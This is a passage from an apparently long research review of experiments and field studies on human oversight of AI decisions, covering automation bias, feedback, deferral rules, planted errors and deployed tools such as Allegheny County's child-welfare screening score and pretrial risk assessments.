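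Designers often try to help people make that choice by showing them how the AI reached its answer or how confident it is. In the meta-analysis, neither made a significant difference on average. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that participants rarely had a chance to learn how to use this information.

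They went back to all 74 papers and coded features of each experimental condition that might help or hinder learning. Two researchers coded each study independently, and a team member settled disagreements. Participants typically came for a single session of about 30 cases, had no practice and never found out whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with outcome feedback, where participants learned the correct answer, usually after every case. These conditions supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes.

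Berger and colleagues then estimated how the effect differed with and without feedback. They averaged over many statistical models, giving more weight to those that fitted the data better, and used the better of the person and the AI as the baseline:

| Conditions | g without feedback | g with feedback | Estimated difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 | 0.12 | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
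| With AI explanations | −0.31 | 0.30 | 0.60 (0 to 0.94) |

When people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback on outcomes, the person and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two did alone. One plausible reason is that an explanation makes an answer more convincing whether or not the answer is right, and people can learn which explanations to distrust only if they see the outcomes.

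The evidence that feedback helps is still tentative. The result for feedback combined with explanations comes from 24 effect sizes, and its interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the tasks with feedback may have suited people better. Berger and colleagues reran the analysis with each of the original moderators added, and the direction of the effects stayed the same, but they agree that only an experiment could establish the cause.

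Feedback is also harder to provide outside the laboratory. A loan officer who rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. A radiologist may learn months later, or not at all, that a scan she passed as normal showed an early tumor. An organization that wants its reviewers to learn often has to create the feedback itself, for example by thoroughly investigating a random sample of cases and telling the reviewers the results.

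### Assigning cases instead of combining judgments

If people combine their judgment with an AI's badly, an organization could instead use deferral, in which the AI handles some cases and passes the rest to a person. Only three experiments in the meta-analysis divided the work in advance. In one, described in Vaccaro and colleagues' supplement, an AI learned to classify images and to predict how a person would classify them. It classified an image itself when its confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted for the person, and passed on the rest. Together they were 84 percent accurate, compared with 67 percent for people alone and 75 percent for the AI alone. Across the three experiments, the average gain was not statistically significant, and in one of them people alone did better than people with the AI.

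In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability that a patient had various chest conditions. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. In the first of the experiment's three designs, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 with each of these four sets of information, according to *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reuses the data. Agarwal and colleagues scored the answers against the pooled judgment of five experienced chest radiologists, since most of the conditions have no definitive test.

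The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78 percent of the radiologists, yet seeing them did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The radiologists' estimates moved toward the AI's predictions, becoming more accurate when the AI was very confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy, so the radiologists could use relevant information that the AI lacked.

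A perfectly rational radiologist could not do worse on average with more information. Agarwal and colleagues found that two mistakes best explain the results. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading, and they treated the two as independent evidence although both came from the same X-ray. If a radiologist and an AI both suspect pneumonia because of the same shadow, the second opinion adds less information than it seems to. Giving the AI too little weight would by itself only reduce the benefit of its help, but treating overlapping evidence as independent can make a radiologist's decisions worse than if she had never seen the prediction.

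Agarwal and colleagues then calculated, for each possible AI prediction, whether the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist who could see the prediction should make the diagnosis. They counted the cost of the radiologist's time as well as the quality of the diagnosis, so a case could be assigned to the AI even if a radiologist would diagnose it more accurately. Most cases went to the AI alone or to the radiologist alone. If radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own information correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI help, so training might change who should make the diagnosis.

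A second experiment went further and tested assignment rules on new decisions. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people online to judge whether factual statements were true. An AI gave each statement a calibrated probability x of being true. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If a person sees x and decides, she is right with some probability V(x), which the researchers measured. The machine should therefore take the final decision whenever

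V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

For instance, if the AI gives a statement a 95 percent chance of being true and people who see that figure are right only 90 percent of the time, handing them the statement costs five points of accuracy. If the AI says 55 percent and people are right 65 percent of the time, they should decide. (The accuracies of 90 and 65 percent are invented.)

In the experiment, people did worse than the AI when its confidence was high, mostly because they trusted their own judgment too much. The best rule let the AI decide those cases and gave people the uncertain ones. This rule did better than full automation, so human judgment was useful, but mainly in the uncertain cases. In a second round with five different rules, the researchers' predictions of each rule's accuracy were within 1.6 percentage points. Showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain cases made almost no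 difference.

The AI in that experiment was OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. The August 2026 version of the paper estimates the results with the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. The best rule would still send a substantial share of statements to people, though far fewer than with GPT-4o, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. This estimate assumes that V(x) stays the same, which may not hold, since the statements that remain difficult for a stronger model may also be harder for people.

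### Doctors using language models

Trials with professionals and newer language models show the same pattern. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answers with the passages it cited, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

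The AI did better still. The study's counts imply that it was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent. Treating the physicians as its reviewers gives the following:

| AI's answer | Decisions | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 577 | 67 |
| Wrong | 92 | 31 | 61 |

The physicians corrected 34 percent of the AI's errors but replaced 10 percent of its right answers with wrong ones, so they made 128 errors, compared with 92 for the AI alone. At those rates, their review would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong more than about 24 percent of the time. In 61 of the 67 cases where a physician rejected a right answer from the AI, the physician had started with a wrong answer and kept it.

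Citations influenced whether the physicians kept their own answers. When the AI was wrong and the physicians had at first been right, they kept their answers in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the citations supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the cases were grouped by the physicians' own ratings rather than at random. The physicians also answered every question twice, so some of their overall improvement may have come from thinking again.

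*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since extended) used 100 cases adapted from doctors' requests to specialists at Stanford. These cases are much closer to treating patients than multiple-choice questions are. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions by how much harm a patient could suffer if a doctor took a wrong one or left out a right one. In the paper's trial, 101 generalist physicians each wrote treatment plans for six cases: two with ordinary references, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked.

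The score combined the share of a plan's recommendations that were appropriate with the share of appropriate actions that the plan included. It weighted a moderate potential harm 8 times as heavily as a mild one, and a severe one 24 times as heavily. Physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than leading models alone on the same cases. Those who used the AI sent it fewer than two messages per case on average and left many of its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and the AI as they had used it, because the physicians knew things that the AI had missed.

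Scoring may explain part of the gap. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing if a plan only implied it, and busy doctors may not write down advice they consider obvious. The models had nearly the same instructions as the physicians but less reason to be brief.

Wu and colleagues also had AI models review one another's plans. This improved the results only when a strong model made the final decision, so a weak final reviewer seems to be a problem whether it is a person or a machine. Teams of models from different companies did better than one model reviewing itself, probably because their errors overlapped less.

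### What these experiments leave out

The meta-analysis covers studies only up to June 2023, so nearly all of its systems are far weaker than current ones. For 65 of the 370 effect sizes, researchers simulated the AI instead of using a working system. As models improve, AI alone should outperform people alone on more tasks, and on such tasks adding a person lowered performance. However, the average effect of combining people and AI, compared with the better of the two alone, rose from −0.56 in studies published in 2020 to 0.11 in those from 2023. The 2023 figure is not distinguishable from zero, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the rise only as a possible sign of progress.

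The participants were often crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, rather than the people who would do the job. Crowdworkers were the participants in 164 of the effect sizes. The meta-analysis found no significant difference between experts and others, but that comparison covers many unrelated tasks. An expert who outperforms the AI in her field is in a very different position from a crowdworker judging hotel reviews.

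Most of the experiments also measured accuracy or a similar average rather than harm, although a person reviewing an AI's decisions can add errors and still reduce harm. According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a referee raised this objection to an early version of the meta-analysis, arguing that organizations keep people involved in high-stakes decisions because they worry about rare, costly errors, which average performance doesn't capture. The published paper says that including people may be worthwhile if they reduce such errors, but it doesn't establish that they do. An experiment with 30 cases per person would rarely contain such an error. Medical research has the same gap. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in health care, more than 95 percent of which used accuracy as their main measure.

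A person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues studied. Berger and colleagues found only two effect sizes, out of 370, in which the system acted unless a person vetoed it. All 370 came from laboratory or online settings where participants had no other tasks. The figures for "AI alone" usually come from running a model on prepared test cases, so they don't include what can go wrong when a machine decides by itself in daily use, such as a faulty data feed that nobody notices or applicants who learn to fool the model.

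## Experiments in which reviewers face a wrong AI

Most test sets contain few cases in which the AI is wrong, so average accuracy is a poor measure of how reviewers handle its errors. Researchers therefore plant errors by taking cases with known answers and choosing which ones the AI will get wrong. They then measure how often reviewers correct these errors. If reviewers also see correct outputs, researchers can measure how often those are wrongly overridden.

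A good experiment measures both how often reviewers reject wrong outputs and how often they accept correct ones. If every output in a trial were wrong, a reviewer who rejected everything would look excellent. It also helps to have a group that works without the AI. A radiologist who misses a tumor that the software also missed might have missed it alone, so only the extra misses among people who see the wrong output count as automation bias.

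Wrong computer advice has misled physicians in experiments for two decades. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) describes a 2004 study of mammograms in which experienced physicians failed to overrule 33 to 48 percent of the wrong advice. They therefore corrected 52 to 67 percent of it, assuming that overruling the advice meant giving the right reading. In a 2003 study, physicians read electrocardiograms more accurately with correct advice, but their accuracy fell far below its unaided level when the system was occasionally wrong.

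### An AI that failed in steps

"Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics", published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, reports a randomized trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI. The AI's accuracy was 90 percent in the first block of cases, then 60 percent, then 50 percent, and zero in the last block. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 percent to about 58 percent, according to Neely's *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026).

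The AI was wrong on every case in the last block, so every right decision there was a correction, and the correction rate was 58 percent. In the first block the physicians were less accurate than the AI, so they must have overturned some of its right answers. Their false override rate was between 10 percent (if they corrected none of its errors) and 21 percent (if they corrected all of them). If they corrected 58 percent of its errors there too, their false override rate was about 16 percent. At those rates, their review would lower the error rate only if the AI were wrong more than about 22 percent of the time.

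The physicians' review therefore did some harm while the AI worked well and a great deal of good once it had failed, since every decision in the last block would have been wrong without the physicians. It is harder to judge how far the AI misled them, because the researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in that block. Some physicians would probably have made mistakes on this contradictory evidence even without the AI.

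Only six of the 48 physicians volunteered that the system had got worse, and 18 said so when the researchers asked them directly. Even six reports could be enough to reveal the decline if someone collected them. If each reviewer independently has a 12.5 percent chance of reporting it, at least one reviewer in a group of ten will report it about 74 percent of the time, and at least one in a group of twenty about 93 percent of the time.

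An organization could also detect the failure without any reports. On the assumptions above, the physicians overrode about 21 percent of the AI's answers in the first block and at least 58 percent in the last. An alarm triggered by a rise in the override rate would have gone off even though most of the physicians had not noticed a change. According to Neely, the researchers favor such controls because a deployer can see patterns across thousands of decisions that no individual reviewer can.

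### Nurses and misleading predictions

In a study described in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University varied how wrong the AI was from case to case. 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed 10 historical intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about the patient. They worked with no AI, an AI-predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, AI annotations highlighting relevant data, or both the prediction and the annotations.

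Participants performed well if they were more concerned about patients who had an emergency than about patients who didn't. Compared with working without AI, they did 53 to 67 percent better with the most correct predictions and 96 to 120 percent worse with the most misleading ones.

A loss of more than 100 percent is possible because the scale measures how well people distinguish emergencies from other patients. Suppose a nurse's concern without AI averages 7 out of 10 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of three points. If she does 60 percent better, the gap grows to 4.8 points. If she does 100 percent worse, she no longer distinguishes between the groups, and at 120 percent worse she is slightly more concerned about the other patients than about the emergencies.

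The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses handled easily by themselves. A human reviewer should be best placed to catch errors in these cases, yet participants misjudged them when they saw a misleading prediction. A person can therefore lose the independent judgment that makes her useful as a check once she sees the output. Shi and colleagues' participants likewise gave fewer correct answers to the questions that Sonnet got wrong after they had seen its candidate answers.

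A hospital that looked only at average performance might not notice that nurses judge patients much worse when the AI misleads them. If every prediction were either of the most correct or of the most misleading kind, the nurses would do better on average with the AI than without it, as long as it misled them in fewer than roughly a third of cases.

### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

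People may accept a wrong recommendation because it comes from a machine, or because they would accept almost any recommendation. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, separated the two explanations in an experiment with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers.

Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, each already marked correct or incorrect. The exercise came with a grade of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to either a colleague or an AI grading system. The grade was always wrong. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2. The teacher then graded the exercise.

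The planted error was three points each time, which makes it possible to estimate how much of it the teachers removed:

| Planted error | Supposed grader | Average distance from the fair grade after review | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | Colleague | 1.38 | 54% |
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | AI | 1.58 | 47% |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | Colleague | 1.93 | 36% |
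| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | AI | 1.81 | 40% |

After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the gap for the harsh grade was 0.30 points (22 percent) larger when the grade came from the AI. For the lenient grade, the difference between the two labels was not statistically significant.

The label had much less influence than the grade. On average, teachers left in place about half of a harsh error and more than half of a lenient one, even when they had the correct answers in front of them and believed a colleague had made the error. Having a human grade first instead of the AI would have removed only a small part of the problem. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) similarly found that wrong advice made physicians less accurate at reading chest X-rays, whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a human.

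Attributing the grade to an AI made teachers correct less of the error, though only when the error had lowered the student's mark. Goulas and colleagues found this effect mainly among teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers, so schools shouldn't use these traits to choose reviewers.

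The cause of the effect is less certain. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of it to teachers' belief that the AI was competent. But teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both versions, though the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh. They also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice.

No teacher saw a correct recommendation, so the experiment can't measure how often teachers override correct ones. It also can't show whether teachers who distrust high grades from an AI would overturn a high grade that a student deserved.

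### Discriminatory recommendations

Bias is harder to plant than other errors because it often exists only in the pattern of many decisions. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. These participants added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of the return on a loan to give back to the lender. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favored men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models used neither gender nor nationality.

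In the experiment, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each made 12 choices between two applicants. They decided either alone or with grades from a fair model or a generic one, and the researchers paid them according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The professionals seldom followed either kind of AI, and they followed both equally often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias.

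The advice still changed whom they discriminated against. Without AI advice, the professionals favored women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, they favored men and also discriminated against Italians. A small, consistent influence can reverse a slight preference, even if the person ignores the AI most of the time. A low rate of agreement with an AI is therefore poor evidence that reviewers are resisting its bias.

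A correction rate can't be computed here, because choosing a man over a woman in one pair isn't necessarily an error. Reviewers can see a pattern of discrimination only by examining hundreds of decisions together, not one pair at a time. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends such monitoring, along with giving decision-makers data about their own possible biases.

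Professionals who wanted to earn more also had a reason to follow the discriminatory advice, because the generic models were right about 91 to 92 percent of the time on the researchers' data and the fair ones about 85 percent. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

An experiment at the University of Washington found something closer to classic automation bias. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* explains that participants picked three of five candidates to interview. Four were equally qualified, and names and affiliations indicated their race. Participants' choices tended to follow the AI's racial bias. With equal candidates they had little else to go on, whereas the European professionals could weigh education, income, age and an interview score against the AI's overall grade. This may explain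 why the Washington participants went along with the AI and the European professionals mostly ignored it.

### "Cognitive surrender"

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School use the term "cognitive surrender" for when people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of relying on their own intuition or deliberation. They tested the idea in three experiments with more than 1,300 participants and nearly 10,000 trials, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026).

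In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong and let them consult a chatbot. The researchers secretly controlled whether the chatbot was right. In the first experiment, accuracy relative to having no chatbot was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made participants more confident, even when it had misled them.

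By these numbers, the chatbot would help on average unless it were wrong more than about 62 percent of the time. The results are more troubling for oversight, because people who solve a puzzle correctly alone but get it wrong with a faulty chatbot have the skill to correct the error and don't use it. A supervisor also can't find the affected decisions by asking reviewers which ones they feel unsure about, because their confidence doesn't indicate where the errors are.

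### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Requiring reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the AI's output may keep it from displacing their own judgment. Psychologists call this a form of cognitive forcing. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes a study that supports this approach. People who saw the AI's recommendation first deferred to it more. The effect occurred among both physicians and laypeople, and it was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first.

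The heart-sound trial had the opposite result. One group of physicians formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer, but this did not improve their performance. In the last block, the AI was always wrong, so accuracy was also the rate at which physicians corrected it. That rate was 52 percent in this group and 65 percent in the group that saw the AI's answer first.

The studies may conflict partly because they emphasize different outcomes. Reviewers who defer less to the AI accept fewer of its wrong answers, but also fewer of its right ones. Under Berger and colleagues' formula, a caseworker who is right 80 percent of the time alone corrects 48 percent of the AI's wrong answers and overrides 8 percent of its right ones. Suppose that judging the case before seeing the advice makes her 20 percentage points less likely to follow advice she disagrees with, whether it is right or wrong.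 She then corrects 64 percent of the wrong answers but overrides 12 percent of the right ones. On balance, she removes more errors than before if the AI is wrong 30 percent of the time, but adds more than before if it is wrong 10 percent of the time.

That can't explain the result in the last block, where there were no right answers to reject, but the mismatched cues might. A first judgment protects a reviewer only if it is usually right, and a physician who has committed to a wrong reading may defend it. Most of the dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study who rejected a right answer from the AI kept the wrong answer they had started with. Chance may also have contributed to the heart-sound result, since the 48 physicians were split into two small groups.

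Judging first is therefore most promising where reviewers are skilled, have sound evidence of their own, and face an AI that is often wrong. It also takes more time per case than any other remedy, because the reviewer has to do the whole task every time.

### Explanations and confidence displays

Adding explanatory annotations to the AI's predictions did not significantly change the nurses' judgments, even where the highlighted data contradicted the prediction. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said its effect overwhelmed that of the annotations. Annotations shown without a prediction had effects similar to the predictions' but weaker, so even highlighting the data could mislead nurses.

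The Joint Research Centre's researchers gave professionals more warning about the generic AI than most employers would. They said that relying on it might lead the professionals to discriminate, showed how much weight it gave to gender and nationality, and displayed the separate grade that each characteristic contributed. The professionals still followed the generic AI as often as the fair one.

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant average benefit from explanations, though some do help. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who had the right answer usually kept it despite wrong advice if they judged that none of the AI's citations supported the advice. Reviewers can check a citation against the claim, which may reveal an error. With a list of the factors that a model weighted, they can spot bad weighting only if they already know what the weights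 should be.

Experience may matter too. Columbia DBMI describes physicians as using an explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople and less experienced clinicians were more likely to adopt its reasoning as their own. The nursing students fit this account, but the explanations didn't help the experienced human resources and banking professionals resist the generic AI.

Showing reviewers the AI's confidence can in principle help them decide which cases to check, but it is most harmful when the AI is confident and wrong, because reviewers may then relax on a case that needs their attention. The predictions in the nurse experiment were already a kind of confidence display, since each was a percentage chance of an emergency. In Agarwal and colleagues' statement-checking experiment, showing people the AI's probability for uncertain cases made almost no difference. Organizations have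 better reason to use the AI's confidence to choose which cases people review than to expect reviewers to act on the number.

### Training, practice and feedback

General training in AI doesn't prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in which physicians with such training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into ChatGPT's suggestions on three cases. Those physicians' diagnostic accuracy averaged 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for the group with error-free suggestions, according to the newsletter AI-Rx.

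That average includes three cases in which both groups saw good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, and all the cases were about equally difficult, accuracy on the cases with wrong advice was only about 62 percent. Every participant had the training, so the trial didn't test whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

Practice on the task itself has produced mixed results. A meta-analysis of learning by Berger and colleagues found tentative signs that people work better with an AI when they learn the right answer after each case. But *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of working with it.

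The disagreement may arise partly because repetition is different from feedback. A reviewer who sees 300 outputs without ever learning which were wrong becomes familiar with the AI, which may only make her trust it more. She needs to learn the outcomes in a form that exposes the AI's errors.

Patient outcomes can fail to reveal an AI's errors. Digital Health Insights describes experiments in which doctors failed to recognize an AI's classification errors despite evidence against the classifications. In the second experiment, patients healed equally often with and without the treatment, but the doctors still didn't notice. The researcher Viñas attributes this partly to causal illusion, the belief that one event causes another when the two are unrelated. If 70 of 100 treated patients recover, an AI that recommended the treatment seems to be doing well. A doctor can discover the error only by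 learning that 70 of 100 untreated patients also recovered. Good feedback therefore has to include outcomes for untreated patients, which are easier to provide in a training session than on a ward.

The University of Washington study included a brief exercise aimed at reviewers' own bias. Bias fell by only 13 percent when participants began with an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link groups with good or bad qualities.

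### Seeded errors

Neely recommends that companies plant known errors in the cases under review, much as researchers do, then measure how often reviewers catch them and set thresholds at which the machine must defer to a person. He cites no trial showing that this makes reviewers better, so the main reason to do it is to measure how well they catch errors.

Measuring a reviewer's correction rate takes more planted errors than a manager might expect. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her correction rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 46 to 74 percent. Narrowing the interval to five points on either side takes about 370 planted errors. An agency could reach that precision sooner by pooling several reviewers' results, but it wouldn't learn which reviewers need help.

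Seeding errors may also improve reviewers' attention. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and planting 300 errors among 10,000 outputs that already contain 100 would raise the error rate from 1 percent to nearly 4 percent. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that recruiters pay less attention as an AI improves, because they have more reason to delegate, so people and AI together may perform best with a lower-quality AI. Seeded errors could keep people alert without making the AI worse, provided that someone removes every planted error before it reaches a claimant or patient.

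Reviewers who know about the planted errors might simply become more suspicious and overturn more correct outputs too. Managers can detect this by including outputs they know are correct and counting how many the reviewers overturn.

Testing reviewers with planted errors is also limited because people can plant only errors that they recognize as errors. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, would not have planted fraud flags based on averaged wages, because it accepted the averaging. Its employees could have caught every planted error and still approved thousands of wrong findings.

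### Incentives and smaller caseloads

Paying people for good decisions didn't produce good oversight in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. The professionals earned no more with AI than without it, because they so often rejected advice that would have earned them more. But everyone had the same kind of incentive, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pay.

Shaw and Nave tested incentives more directly. In their third experiment, they offered participants money for each right answer and told them how they had done. Performance improved, but a faulty chatbot still lowered accuracy. Because the payments and feedback were introduced together, it is unclear which helped.

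The basis for a reviewer's bonus probably matters as much as whether there is one. A bonus for every error caught rewards reviewers for overriding the machine more often, with no penalty for changing correct outputs to wrong ones. Paying for the accuracy of the final decision avoids this, but the organization must then establish the correct answer even in cases where the reviewer and the machine agreed.

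There is less evidence on caseload. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality notes that people over-rely on automation particularly under time pressure or a high workload. It adds that clinics often adopt AI to save effort, but clinicians save that effort only if they review its output less carefully. None of the experiments described here randomly assigned some reviewers fewer cases than others, which is the comparison an employer would want.

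These experiments suggest that extra time alone isn't enough. The Greek teachers had only one exercise to grade, with the answers already marked, and still left about half of the error uncorrected. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave put some participants under time pressure, and the chatbot's errors misled people with or without it. A caseworker with 96 seconds per flag probably can't check income records properly. She could with ten minutes, but she may still need a reason to open the file.

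### Whether experts would do better at work

Defenders of human oversight can reply that these experiments understate what experts do at work. A physician can examine the patient again, ask a colleague or order another test, and she knows that a mistake could harm the patient. In one deployed system, child-welfare staff resisted wrong risk scores.

The reply is strongest for tasks that removed information an expert would normally use. Physicians classifying recorded heart sounds couldn't question a patient, and the nurses judged past cases from a display. Several Greek teachers told the researchers that fair grading depends on circumstances such as illness, learning difficulties or family problems, none of which appeared in the exercise. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists improved when they saw the patient's clinical history.

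This criticism is weaker when applied to the participants. Goulas and colleagues studied working teachers with about 20 years' experience on average, and Gaudeul and colleagues studied professionals working in the two fields they were judging. The heart-sound trial used physicians, though 38 percent of them were still in training. Only the nursing study relied mainly on students. The Wharton puzzles were not specific to any profession. When Viñas and her colleagues compared their doctors with laypeople from an earlier study, the doctors seemed no better at identifying the AI's errors.

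Reviewers can also perform better in experiments than they would at work. Neely points out that the heart-sound physicians knew they were in an experiment, and doubts that a credit officer approving an AI's output fifty times a day would do better. The AI also failed much more abruptly than most AIs do in real use. Users have far less reason to suspect a tool whose accuracy falls from 95 to 90 percent over a year than one that is suddenly always wrong.

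A personal stake in the outcome may make an expert more attentive, but it can also discourage her from overriding the machine. The doctors who used NarxCare were treating patients in pain and could lose their licenses, and many followed the score.

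## Deployed systems in which a person has the final say

Experimenters can plant errors because nobody gets hurt when a participant accepts one. Doing so in a working court, hospital or welfare office would usually be unethical, so researchers look for cases in which a software fault, a lottery or a staff rota created similar conditions. These studies are less controlled than experiments, but the people in them are doing their own jobs, with the information, time and authority those jobs give them.

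### A faulty score on a child-abuse hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call workers decide whether to "screen in" each report, which means sending a social worker to visit the family. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses government records to predict whether the county will place a child outside the home and whether someone will report the child again. The tool scores each child in the report from 1 to 20 on both predictions and shows the worker the highest score. If a placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", but a worker can still close it with a supervisor's approval.

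Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been returning zeros instead of real values. A family with a long child-welfare history could therefore appear to have none. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment, since researchers could not ethically have shown workers wrong scores on purpose. They recalculated each report's correct score and compared it with the one the worker saw. For example, two reports might both have shown a 13 when the correct scores were 13 and 18. Workers who only followed the number would screen in both kinds of report equally often. The analysis covers 11,802 reports and excludes those that the law required the county to investigate.

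The workers relied on more than the displayed score. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. The social workers' visits suggest that this was good judgment. The county provided services in more than half of the underrated reports that workers screened in, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

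Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They screened in 66 percent of all the reports that the tool labeled mandatory, and 57 percent of those that it labeled mandatory by mistake. They therefore rejected 43 percent of the mistaken labels, but also roughly 30 percent of the correct ones. Those latter rejections were not necessarily errors, because the tool estimates long-term risk from records and has no access to what the caller said. The study can't provide a true correction rate because it compares workers' decisions with the tool's repaired score, which has the same limits, and not with what was best for the child.

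The workers seem to have used the tool's score without depending on it. Their decisions changed when the tool arrived, so ignoring it completely can't explain why they seemed immune to its faults. They screened in about 45 percent of reports both before and after, but they chose different ones. Among reports that deserved the mandatory label, the share screened in rose from 58 to 71 percent. The share of investigated reports that led to a new case rose from 18 to 21 percent.

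The workers could do this partly because they heard or read the caller's account and could open the county's records, which still held the correct values. A worker who looked up a family's history would see the earlier contacts that the tool had counted as zero. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing workers only the score may have helped too. If the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score, workers might have noticed the fault, but they might also have trusted the display and stopped opening the records. The study can't show which of these conditions mattered most, because the county never varied them. It also doesn't establish whether people hired after 2016, who have never worked without a score, would do as well.

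### Judges with and without a risk score

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can await trial at home or must first deposit money (cash bail). Dozens of jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, be arrested for a new crime, or be arrested for a violent one. A local formula turns the ratings into a recommendation.

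When Dane County, Wisconsin, introduced the PSA risk score in 2017, it gave judges the score in a randomly chosen half of hearings. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 1,891 first arrests from this trial, using interim data on about 40 percent of its cases. The paper compares decisions made by a judge alone, a judge with the score, and the score alone. It counts a decision as wrong if the decision freed someone who went on to offend or miss court, or demanded cash bail from someone who would have done neither.

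Nobody can observe what a defendant would have done if the judge had not demanded bail. The researchers could still calculate the difference in error rates between a judge with the score and a judge without it, because the score was provided at random and the two groups of defendants were therefore alike. The score never decided a case by itself, so they could calculate only a range of possible results for a system in which it did.

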